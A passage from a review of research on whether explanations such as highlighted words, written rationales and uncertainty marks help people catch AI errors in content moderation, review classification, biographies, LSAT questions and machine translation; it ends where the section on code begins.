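Participants rated six negative emotions before and after the task, each on a five-point scale. The total rating rose by 3.4 points without an explanation and by 1.7 with highlights, a significant difference. The researchers suggest that highlights let people look at the few most hateful words without reading the whole sentence. That may protect moderators, but Carton and colleagues blamed the same habit for missed toxicity.

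Average accuracy was 47.6% with highlights and 46.5% with counterfactuals. The researchers report this difference as significant, with an effect size of about a third. But a gap of 1.1 points is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Both averages are below the 50% a participant could have scored by accepting every verdict. The study therefore gives no good reason to think highlights improve accuracy. Participants also took longer with either kind of explanation than without one.

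To test whether reading the tweets increased prejudice, the researchers asked participants before and after the task how much they agreed with three negative statements about China and other Asian countries. On a five-point scale, average agreement rose by 0.10 without an explanation and by 0.19 with counterfactuals. The edited tweet in a counterfactual may still be hateful, and showing that the classifier accepts it could make its message seem acceptable.

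Some effects differed between Asian and non-Asian participants.

| Display and measure | Asian | Non-Asian | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals: rise in negative emotions | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.045 |
| Counterfactuals: time for 12 tweets | 257 s | 349 s | 0.012 |
| Highlights: rise in agreement with negative statements | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.083 |

With counterfactuals, Asian participants were faster but more distressed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could save money by giving such posts to moderators from the targeted group, who would suffer emotionally. With highlights, the groups did not differ significantly in distress. The researchers ran many tests, and most of the p-values were only slightly below 0.05, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

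### Why highlights fail on the hard cases

Highlights are least informative when the classifier is wrong, judging by the examples in *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026). Dhara and Sheth trained a classifier on news comments and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 94% accurate, but it missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments, and 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were harmless.

Dhara and Sheth then used SHAP and integrated gradients to score the words in selected comments. In correctly flagged comments, several words together supported the verdict. In false positives, the scores often concentrated on one swear word or political term that was harmless in context. In false negatives, the scores were weak and spread out, because the toxicity was indirect and no word expressed it.

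One false positive was a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". If the interface highlighted "deplorable", a moderator would see that the word had influenced the classifier. But the moderator would recognize the allusion only if they knew that Clinton had once used the word to describe some of Donald Trump's supporters.

A single marked word might therefore be a sign of a false alarm. But the evidence is a few examples from one classifier, and short comments also tend to have few high-scoring words when the classifier is right. The marks offer no comparable clue for implied hate, where the software may mark a few words almost arbitrarily or none at all. A moderator who sees an unmarked comment, perhaps because another user reported it, could take the lack of marks as a sign that the comment is harmless.

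Inoffensive words can also cause false alarms. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language models' verdicts with crowd ratings of 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments that had no second-person words, such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. The pattern held among comments of similar length and, to varying degrees, for all seven language models in the study.

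To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers changed "you" to "they" and made similar changes to other second-person words. The share of harmless comments that Haiku flagged fell by 4.8 percentage points for comments with one such word and by 13.0 points for those with three. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the share. These effects are smaller than the gap between 12% and 51%, so other features of comments that address someone must matter too.

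One comment began "You're lecturing a fence post". Haiku called it toxic, but not when it began with "They're" instead. The verdict therefore depended on "You", and highlighting that word would correctly show this. A moderator who knew about this bias could then overturn the verdict. The highlight would be missing if the designer had excluded common words, and it might also be missing in a comment with several second-person words, because each could have too small an effect to be marked. This is an inference, since Yue and Vance did not calculate word scores.

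### Stating what the post implies

When the words of a post don't reveal the problem, an explanation can state what the post implies. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 454 crowdworkers, who each judged 30 posts. Ten of the posts were easy. A classifier had got the other 20 wrong; half of these contained subtle stereotypes, and half were harmless but looked toxic.

In the four conditions, participants saw no explanation, the name of the targeted group, a statement written by GPT-3.5, or a statement written by the researchers. For a toxic post, the statement named the group and the implied stereotype. For a harmless one, it gave a reason to allow the post, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

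The researchers' statements raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points overall, by 7.2 on the subtly toxic posts, and by 7.7 on the harmless posts that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's statements raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points, largely because many of the statements were wrong.

| Posts | GPT-3.5's statements that were correct | Accuracy with GPT-3.5's statements | Accuracy with researchers' statements |
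|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The published figures for subtly toxic posts don't quite agree. Subtracting the gains from the accuracies in the table gives an unaided accuracy of 54.0% or 56.9%, depending on the type of statement. If 56.9% is right, GPT-3.5's statements didn't help on these posts.

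The effect of GPT-3.5's explanations varied greatly from post to post. Only 39.7% of unaided participants recognised a stereotype about transgender people in one post, and GPT-3.5's explanation raised this by 20.5 percentage points. For another toxic post, GPT-3.5 explained why the post was harmless, and only 39.8% of participants who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without help.

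These statements are also close to verdicts. The researchers' statements were right for all 30 posts, so a participant who always followed them would have scored 100%. Part of the gain may have come from following a correct hint rather than thinking harder about the post. The experiment also didn't include highlights, so it doesn't show that statements work better than they do on the same posts.

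Naming the targeted group gave no clear benefit. The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15 in all three conditions with help, even when the help was only a word or two. More participants found the task mentally demanding with just the group's name (56%) than with a full statement (41%). The name may have prompted them to look for a prejudice it didn't describe.

Fluent but wrong explanations are especially risky when a harmless post has been flagged. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it wasn't, for each of 100 tweets. The explanations led the 2,400 participants to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. With the simplest prompt, participants found the right argument much more persuasive than the wrong one for hateful tweets (3.60 against 2.33 out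 of 5), but found the wrong argument slightly more persuasive for harmless tweets (3.37 against 3.03). The researchers suggest showing both arguments side by side to reduce this risk. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but their wrong arguments could be more convincing.

### Marks with a reason attached

A highlight can also come with a short reason. In *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), one model marked passages that expressed a hostile intent, such as a threat or an insult, and named the intent. Another display marked mentions of social groups. The researchers had 100 crowdworkers judge posts from a collection with a lot of implied hate, and used randomly placed marks as placebos.

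| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent highlights | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |

This is the strongest evidence here for highlights, because the placebo shows that the gain depended on which words were marked. People with intent highlights also did better than the classifier, which was right 70% of the time. Highlighting mentions of groups barely helped, perhaps because both hateful and harmless posts contain them.

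However, the intent highlights came from a separate model, trained on passages marked by GPT-4o, that looked for hostile intent. They were not attributions explaining the classifier's verdict. Labelling a passage as a threat also strongly suggests that the post is hateful, so participants may have used the labels as a second verdict. The study used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed, which may have excluded the most ambiguous cases.

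*ComplLLM* (2026) describes a similar combination for chatbot conversations. A language model learned to pick out patterns, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", that help correct an existing human label. It showed the pattern's name with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether the last response in each of 28 conversations was toxic. The researchers always showed them the existing label and varied the other information.

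| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| A second verdict, from an AI model | 48.2% |
| Patterns chosen without regard to the existing label | 48.0% |
| Patterns chosen to correct the existing label, with excerpt and explanation | 60.9% |

The last kind of help was clearly better than the others. Across the whole dataset, the existing label was right about 85% of the time. Unless the conversations in the experiment were much harder than usual, participants would have done better by always accepting that label. The benefit also varied a lot from person to person.

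### Professional moderators

All of these experiments used crowdworkers. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, instead studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three conditions. They saw the post alone, the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke, or the post with coloured passages and a legend naming their roles. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, "immigrants" would be the target and "are parasites" a dehumanising comparison.

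The coloured passages saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, without a significant change in accuracy. The policy text made no difference. Nine of the moderators were significantly faster with the coloured passages and three were slower. All three had seen the coloured passages first, so they may still have been getting used to the posts, which differed from the ones they usually review.

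In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the coloured passages, and 60% said they had used them consistently. Only 8% said they had consistently used the policy text, probably because the moderators already knew the rules. They also said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. In their normal work, they were most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural background, and colouring an unfamiliar slang word doesn't explain what it means.

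Calabrese and colleagues took the highlighted passages from human annotations because the best available model was too inaccurate, then deliberately added errors. A tenth of the posts were harmless but had marks suggesting a violation, and another tenth were hateful but had the wrong passages marked. Moderators' accuracy did not change significantly for either group. The hateful posts are a weak test of over-reliance, because a moderator misled by the marks would still correctly answer "violation". The result for the harmless posts is more informative and suggests that professionals are not easily misled by false marks.

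These results don't show that training removes the problems found with crowdworkers. Every post in the marked condition had some marks, so the study could not test whether professionals overlook hate in unmarked posts. In a real queue, far more than a tenth of posts could be harmless, and moderators used to correct marks might check them less carefully. The study also had no random or unlabelled highlights for comparison, so it is unclear whether the colours or the labels saved time.

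The crowdworkers in the 2020 experiment also had a different job. They guessed what other people would think, while professionals apply written rules and may be able to see the surrounding conversation. Crowdworkers usually had a few dozen posts to get used to a display, while the professionals had hundreds. This could explain why explanations slowed people down in several of the crowdworker studies but saved the professionals time. The crowdworker results are most useful for identifying what could go wrong, such as reviewers missing hate in text that isn't highlighted. Measuring the size of any gain or loss requires tests with the moderators who will use the system.

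Highlights can also help moderators before they judge individual posts. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 crowdworkers to choose keywords for which they thought a toxicity classifier was reliable. The system would then act on a comment only if it contained one of these keywords and the classifier labeled it toxic. Highlighting the words the classifier relied on helped people find keywords more efficiently. Requiring a keyword made the classifier's "toxic" labels more reliable, but when the classifier had been trained on comments from a different website, the combination did no better than keywords alone.

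The researchers had also tried a version of their classifier on a Reddit forum, whose moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms. Reviewing highlights across many comments could help moderators catch such problems earlier. A moderator could easily dismiss one odd highlight on "you", but seeing it on hundreds of harmless comments would reveal a systematic error.

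## Product reviews and short biographies: what reviewers accept when the model is wrong

In the hotel review experiments, the classifier was much more accurate than people, so they could improve just by following it. When people and the model are about equally accurate, following it more often gains little, and to improve, people have to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help them do this.

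### Reviews of beer and books

The experiment had 1,626 crowdworkers, about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. For the reviews, the classifier was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was right on 42 of the 50, close to the accuracy of unaided people in a pilot.

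Participants earned a small sum for each correct answer and an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, a level they could not reach by copying the model. They also found out after each answer whether it was right, which moderators rarely do.

Everyone who had help saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw words highlighted by LIME. The table shows the results for beer reviews.

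| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 82% |
| Verdict and confidence | 89% |
| Verdict, confidence and words supporting the verdict | 88% |
| Model alone | 84% |

People who saw the model's verdict and confidence did better than people or the model alone. The same was true for books and LSAT questions. Highlights brought no further improvement, and the difference between 88% and 89% could easily be due to chance.

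The model was right on 42 of 50 reviews, so a person had to reject at least two or three of its eight errors to score 89%. People could therefore spot some of the errors, but highlights didn't help them spot more. On the beer reviews, highlighting words that supported the verdict made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The same happened on the LSAT questions, which had short written explanations instead of highlights. The gains when the model was right and the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out.

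Book reviews were an exception, because when the model was wrong about them, people with highlights were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its prediction and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the model's mistakes on books obvious and learned to rely on it less. But they also write that the model's errors on books overlapped strongly with people's own, which would make the model's errors harder to notice.

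### Showing both sides when the model is unsure

In the pilot, marking words for both labels in two colours reduced over-reliance compared with marking only the words that supported the model's verdict. But marking both was less helpful when the verdict was right. The researchers therefore designed an adaptive display, which marked words for the predicted label when the model's confidence was high and words for both labels when it was low.

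The model wrongly classified one book review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. The interface highlighted the most positive sentence and, because confidence was low, the most negative one. Without the second highlight, a reader could have stopped at the praise and missed the negative ending.

The dividing line was the model's median confidence, about 89%. It separated right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well on both sets of reviews:

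| Model's confidence | Words marked | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | For the predicted label | 24 | 1 |
| Below the median | For both labels | 18 | 7 |

Seven of the eight errors therefore came with evidence for the other label. Yet the adaptive display did not significantly improve accuracy over the verdict and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. One of the researchers also picked a short, convincing phrase for each label by hand, but people who saw these phrases were no more accurate than people who saw LIME's highlights. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of participants with hand-picked adaptive highlights called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the verdict and confidence.

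The adaptive display made people less likely to agree with uncertain verdicts than when they saw only supporting words. But with two labels, rejecting a verdict means choosing the other label, which was correct for only 7 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so a person who simply becomes more suspicious of these verdicts will usually overturn correct ones.

The switch from one colour to two also gave people no new information, because it depended on a confidence score that was already on the screen. Someone who accepted all 25 of the model's confident predictions and judged the other reviews with the usual unaided accuracy of 82% would score 89%, the same as people who saw the confidence score without highlights. This calculation is rough, because the reviews the model was uncertain about may also have been harder than average for people.

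This is the closest direct test of highlights for borderline cases, but it differs from a test of borderline words in two ways. The display marked words with large attributions, whether or not removing them would have changed the label. It also treated half of all verdicts as unsure, including some with confidence above 80%. Two-colour highlights might work better if they appeared only when the labels were nearly tied, but this experiment didn't test that.

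Few participants reported using the explanations to check the model. In a sample of written comments about how people had used the help, about 5% of those who had seen explanations described checking the model's reasoning, and 9% described using the explanations to skim the text.

### The same recommendations with different reasons

Researchers can test how the choice of highlighted words affects people's decisions by changing the highlights while keeping the model's verdicts the same. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) did this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 600 people, who each read 14 short biographies and decided whether the subject of each was a professor or a teacher.

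A model recommended an answer for each biography. It was right on eight and wrong on six. The wrong recommendations all followed gender stereotypes. The model classified three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

One group saw no highlights, a second saw highlights on task-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw them on gendered words such as "she" and "husband". The highlights came from two simple classifiers, one trained only on task-related words and the other only on words that predict gender. The researchers chose biographies on which the two classifiers agreed, so the two groups with highlights saw the same recommendations, and each group's highlights marked words that its classifier actually used.

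| Words marked | Accuracy | Perceived fairness of the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | not asked |
| Task-related | 56.9% | 3.53 |
| Gendered | 58.0% | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, about the same as all three groups.

People overrode recommendations more often with gendered highlights than with task-related ones. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary for the University of Texas, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points, or less than one extra override per person. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies that overrides that corrected errors accounted for about 2.8 of those points, and overrides that introduced errors for 1.7. The net gain of one point is small enough to be chance.

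The highlights more clearly affected which recommendations people questioned. When gendered words were highlighted, participants more often changed "teacher" to "professor" for women, whether or not the woman was a professor. When task-related words were highlighted, they were less likely to question "professor" for men, even when the man was a teacher.

The highlights changed how errors were distributed between women and men. Without highlights, participants misclassified 41.3% of women professors as teachers but 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights halved the gap to 9.7 points, partly because participants misclassified more of the men. Task-related highlights widened it. Gendered highlights mostly led participants to make different mistakes, but a company that looked only at the gap might conclude that they had helped reviewers find the model's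 mistakes.

Participants who rated the AI least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations on average, and those who rated it most fair rejected 31%. As fairness ratings fell, rejections of correct and incorrect recommendations rose at about the same rate. Participants rated fairness after finishing the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how often they had already disagreed with the AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling reviewers directly about a system's fairness instead of having them infer it from marked words. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in parole decisions. People made fairer decisions by several measures, but automation bias, the tendency to accept advice because it comes from a machine, did not fall significantly. The researchers could not say why decisions became fairer, because they had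 balanced the advice and explanations so that the explanations alone gave no clue to the right answer.

### Do bad reasons come with wrong verdicts?

Reviewers may be judging whether the marked words are good reasons for the verdict and accepting or rejecting it accordingly, which would explain much of this behaviour.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants to think aloud while classifying biographies and predicting incomes. Some participants overrode the AI when the highlighted features conflicted with their own sense of what mattered, but highlighting features still increased over-reliance. People did better when they saw two similar cases with the AI's predictions and the correct answers, which showed them where the AI tended to fail. The sample was small, and most participants had experience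 with machine learning.

Judging the reasons helps only if bad-looking reasons appear more often with wrong verdicts than with right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much a reviewer can learn from them:

odds that the verdict is wrong, given bad-looking words = (wrong verdicts / right verdicts) × (share of wrong verdicts with bad-looking words / share of right verdicts with bad-looking words)

Suppose a model is wrong on 16 of 100 texts, and it highlights bad-looking words for half of its wrong verdicts and a tenth of its right ones. The reviewer will see such words with 8 wrong verdicts and about 8 right ones, so a verdict with bad-looking words has a roughly even chance of being wrong. But if half of the right verdicts also come with bad-looking words, the chance is 16%, the same as before the reviewer looked at the highlights.

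The biographies are an extreme case of uninformative highlights. One group saw gendered words highlighted with every recommendation, right or wrong, so these bad-looking reasons didn't help them tell which recommendations to reject. The mechanism predicts that they would override the AI more often but not be much better at choosing which recommendations to override, which is roughly what happened. It doesn't explain the whole result, because participants also used the gender of the person in the biography to guess which way the AI was biased.

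The product reviews suggest the opposite problem, in which wrong verdicts come with plausible reasons. Many reviews contain both praise and complaints, so an attribution method can often find suitable words for either label. The hand-picked phrases were meant to be convincing, even when they supported the wrong label. If so, highlights should make people accept more of the model's verdicts, both right and wrong. The results for beer reviews fit this prediction, but those for book reviews do not.

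The mechanism is an inference, because participants in neither experiment rated the marked words for each text. Each participant in the biography experiment also saw only one kind of highlight, whereas a real classifier might mark a threat in one post and the name of a social group in the next. If the classifier is wrong more often when it relies on the group's name, its highlights could help a reviewer decide which verdicts to reject.

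### Written explanations that people can check

Written explanations may reveal bad reasoning more clearly than marked words do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared several kinds of help on ten LSAT questions, using 80 university students, 20 in each condition. ChatGPT-5 made the predictions, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on six of the ten. Recovery is the share of wrong predictions that participants replaced with the correct answer.

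| Help in addition to the prediction | Accepted right predictions | Recovery from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the right predictions and corrected more of the wrong ones. Highlights did not improve both in the experiments on reviews and biographies. With the explanations, participants were significantly more accurate than every other group and exceeded the model's own accuracy of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions. Correcting a prediction is harder here than with two labels, because a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

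The evidence for recovery is slightly weaker than the evidence for accuracy. The published test results for the two measures are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The study also had no unaided group for these questions, so it doesn't show whether people did better with the model than alone.

The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had written a plausible argument for each option, including the wrong ones. This may be why they helped less than ChatGPT-5's explanations, since ChatGPT-5's arguments for its own wrong answers may have contained gaps that careful readers could find. The researchers did not test this.

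In a separate experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 24.6% to more than 50%, but adding a written explanation, probabilities or a heatmap of the image made no significant difference. With written explanations, students recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's wrong predictions.

These mixed results are typical. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to improve people's judgement about when to rely on AI, and that in many studies they have made it worse. Explanations may have helped on LSAT questions because readers can check each step of an argument against the passage. Participants could not do this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, where 320 people used a few facts about a person to predict outcomes such as whether a student had passed a course. An explanation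 could point to few absences or long study hours, but those facts could not confirm that the student had passed. About 30% of participants outscored the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% when the explanation was written to persuade, but the difference was not significant.

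## Professional translators: marking the words a model is unsure of

Highlights can also mark uncertain words, which are those the model gave a low or unstable probability when it wrote a text. A translator who edits machine translation corrects the model's own output and can change any word of it, whereas a moderator accepts or rejects a verdict on someone else's text. Uncertain words also differ from influential or borderline words, so experiments with translators can't show whether marking influential or borderline words helps a moderator. The experiments can still show how professionals respond to marks that are only partly right, and whether people who see marks overlook problems elsewhere.

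*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) is the best available test of such highlights with professional translators. The translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, with and without highlights.

### Ten runs with parts of the model switched off

The simplest way to find uncertain words is to look for those to which the model gave a low probability, but a low probability can also mean that the model had several good options. If three synonyms fit a sentence equally well, none of them can have a probability above one third, even though all three would be correct.

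Another method uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes how to judge a translation by leaving it on. The software runs the translation through the model several times, with different parts switched off each time, and measures how much the probabilities vary.

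Sarti and colleagues did this for every token, using ten runs:

vᵢ = (1/10) × Σₜ (sᵢₜ − mean of sᵢ)²

Here sᵢₜ is the negative log-probability of token i in run t. Suppose there are three runs instead of ten, and one token has probabilities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18 while another has 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60. The variance of sᵢₜ across runs is 0.007 for the first token and 0.21 for the second, so this method would highlight the second, even though the first is less probable.

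The researchers set one threshold for minor errors and a higher one for major errors. They then extended the marks from tokens to whole words. If one marked token was enough to mark a word, this is equivalent to scoring each word by its highest-scoring token, so words with more tokens have more chances of being highlighted.

They chose the dropout method after comparing it with plain probability and with XCOMET, a model trained to detect translation errors. They measured how well each method predicted which words at least two of three earlier editors had changed. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if every changed word ranks above every unchanged one.

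| Method | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Variance under dropout | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Trained detector | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| A single earlier editor | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The figures for low probability look wrong because they are worse than chance. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of text that editors changed, which was 15 to 20% here. A follow-up, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), tested the methods against the edits of six people for each language. Dropout variance again scored higher than low probability, but only slightly (0.26 against 0.23), and a random ranking scored 0.17.

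The score for a single editor is also too high, because each editor's own changes helped decide the right answer. In the follow-up, the researchers compared each editor with the other five, and average precision fell to 0.28. Translators often disagree about what needs changing, which limits how accurate any highlights can be.

The dropout method also requires running the model many times, and it works only on models with dropout layers. Sarti and colleagues could not use it on Aya 23, a large language model, because Aya 23 has no such layers. It also would not work on any guard model built without them.

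### Four groups of translators

The experiment involved 42 professionals. For each language, three edited the translations in advance, twelve worked on the main task, and six judged the results. The 24 people in the main task edited the same 51 documents, about 6,800 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The translations came from NLLB, an openly available translation model.

Each translator worked in one of four conditions:

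- no highlights;
- uncertain words, found with dropout;
- errors marked by the trained detector;
- words that earlier editors had changed, as a best case for what highlights could achieve.

Words changed by two of the three earlier editors counted as minor errors, and words changed by all three counted as major ones. The researchers set the dropout thresholds so that the share of highlighted words matched the detector's. The match was poor when measured in characters, with dropout highlights covering 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, compared with 12% for the detector in both languages.

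All the translators first practised with the detector's highlights. The researchers timed them during this practice, then put one fast, one average and one slow translator in each condition for each language. This balanced the groups for speed, but left only three people per group. After the main task, everyone edited a few more texts without highlights.

### Speed and remaining errors

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Individual pace mattered much more. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it accounted for who was editing and which passage they were working on, but only 41% when it did not. Because the model predicts editing time, its positive coefficients for highlights in Italian suggest that the Italian translators became slower. Sarti and colleagues, however, write that highlights significantly increased these translators'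 speed.

The effect also depended on the type of text. Two thirds of the translators who had used highlights took longer with them on biomedical texts than they did later without them, up to twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by a factor of up to three. The researchers suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is marked, but quickly fix a marked awkward phrase in a post. However, the later texts were different, and the biomedical part had only 257 words, so differences in difficulty could explain some of this.

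The six judges then counted the remaining errors in a sample of 148 passages. The table shows the average number per translator, with minor and major errors added together.

| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited translation | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 119 | 84 |
| Trained detector's highlights | 99 | 134 |
| Earlier editors' changes highlighted | 44 | 120 |

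Highlighting uncertain words was associated with fewer errors in Dutch but more in Italian. Translators given the best-case highlights did very well in Italian, but in Dutch they did worse than those given no highlights. The Dutch translators who used the detector's highlights ended up with as many errors as the model had made, partly because the judges found more style problems in their versions. There were three translators for each combination of language and highlighting condition, so differences between individual translators could explain much of this pattern.

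### Finding errors or prompting edits

Translators changed highlighted text more often than the rest. This could mean that the highlights marked real problems, or that translators felt they ought to change anything in colour. To separate these explanations, Sarti and colleagues compared one group's highlights with the edits of translators who had worked on the same text without seeing any, a method they call projection. If those translators also changed the words highlighted for the first group more often than other words, the highlights were marking text that needed changing.

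The results for uncertain words in Dutch show how this works. Highlights covered 20% of the characters. Translators who saw them changed 11% of all characters and 20% of the highlighted ones. Translators without highlights changed 14% of all characters and 22% of those that would have been highlighted. For every 1,000 characters, this gives:

| Characters changed | Saw the highlights | Never saw them |
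|---|---|---|
| Inside highlights | 40 of 200 | 44 of 200 |
| Outside highlights | 70 of 800 | 96 of 800 |
| Total | 110 | 140 |
| Share of changes inside highlights | 36% | 31% |

People who never saw the highlights changed 22% of the characters inside them and 12% of those outside. A change was therefore 1.83 times as likely inside a highlight, so the highlights did help predict where people would edit. For people who saw the highlights, the published ratio is 2.50 (the rounded figures in the table give 2.3).

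People who saw the highlights changed about as much inside them as the other group did, but less outside them, 70 characters instead of 96. That decrease raised the ratio, and the counts suggest that the highlights did not draw people's attention to more problems. People who saw them may have paid less attention to unmarked text, as Carton and colleagues suspected of people judging toxic comments. They may also have avoided needless changes, since this group left the fewest errors in Dutch.

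Individual habits are another possible explanation. On the biomedical texts, the three Dutch translators who worked without highlights changed 2%, 10% and 19% of the characters, so replacing any one of them could have altered the comparison considerably.

The Italian translators reacted differently. They changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12 to 16% with them, so the highlights seem to have prompted more editing. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences between the two groups partly explain the different reactions, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

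Projection also allows a fairer comparison of the highlights themselves, because the edits come from the same people each time. The next table covers translators who saw no highlights, and shows how many times as likely they were to change text inside the projected highlights as text outside them.

| Highlights | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Uncertain words | 2.75 | 1.83 |
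| Trained detector | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| Earlier editors' changes | 6.00 | 2.55 |

All three kinds did better than random words. The detector's ratios were higher than those for uncertain words, but it marked less text. The researchers found no significant difference between the two in how accurately or completely their marks matched the edits people made when they could see the marks.

However, projection measures highlights against the edits of unaided translators, so a highlight on an error that all of them missed counts as a false alarm, even though highlights would be most valuable for those errors.

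### Thirteen planted errors

Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know what is wrong whether or not anyone notices. Sarti and colleagues put 13 serious errors into the translations before computing the highlights. They swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and replaced "alkaline phosphatase" with the name of a different enzyme. In one abstract, they deleted the word for "no" from a sentence saying that there were no significant differences.

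| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Uncertain words | 100% | 60% |
| Trained detector | 62% | 60% |
| Earlier editors' changes | 65% | 63% |

Translators with highlights corrected more of the errors, by 16 to 19 percentage points according to these figures (the researchers report 16 to 20). This is the clearest benefit in the experiment, and it concerns mistakes that can do real harm.

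Translators left many marked errors in place and corrected some unmarked ones. Uncertain-word highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, but translators left 40% of them uncorrected. They did no better than people using the detector, which missed more than a third of the errors. No one in the group without highlights corrected one particular wrong acronym, but the group with earlier editors' highlights corrected it 58% of the time, even though those highlights did not mark it in either language. Perhaps these translators were more alert in general, or were more careful people. Each condition had only six translators across the two languages.

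The perfect detection rate probably overstates what dropout can do. The researchers wrote the planted errors themselves, so the model was scoring words it had not generated and might assign a very low probability. The model's own mistakes are words it assigned a high probability, so they may be much harder to detect this way. A moderation team that tests its reviewers with planted wrong verdicts faces a similar problem if those verdicts are easier to spot than the classifier's real mistakes.

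The translators saw little benefit in the highlights. Most said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They considered the marks fairly accurate but not useful, and several found them distracting. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors. Only one of the translators who saw the best-case highlights said they made the work faster and easier. The researchers had not told the translators which kind of highlights they were seeing.

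The trained detector is particularly prone to missing errors. In the follow-up, Sarti and colleagues found that on another set of Italian translations, an editor had changed 51 to 60% of the words the detector marked, but the detector marked only 26 to 32% of all the changed words. Using the detector's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels worked considerably better. The highlights in the main experiment came from the labels, so a better version of the detector might have helped translators more.

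### Uncertain tokens in computer code

Programmers who use AI to write code also have to find the model's mistakes. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared highlighting tokens that had a probability below 0.694 with highlighting tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

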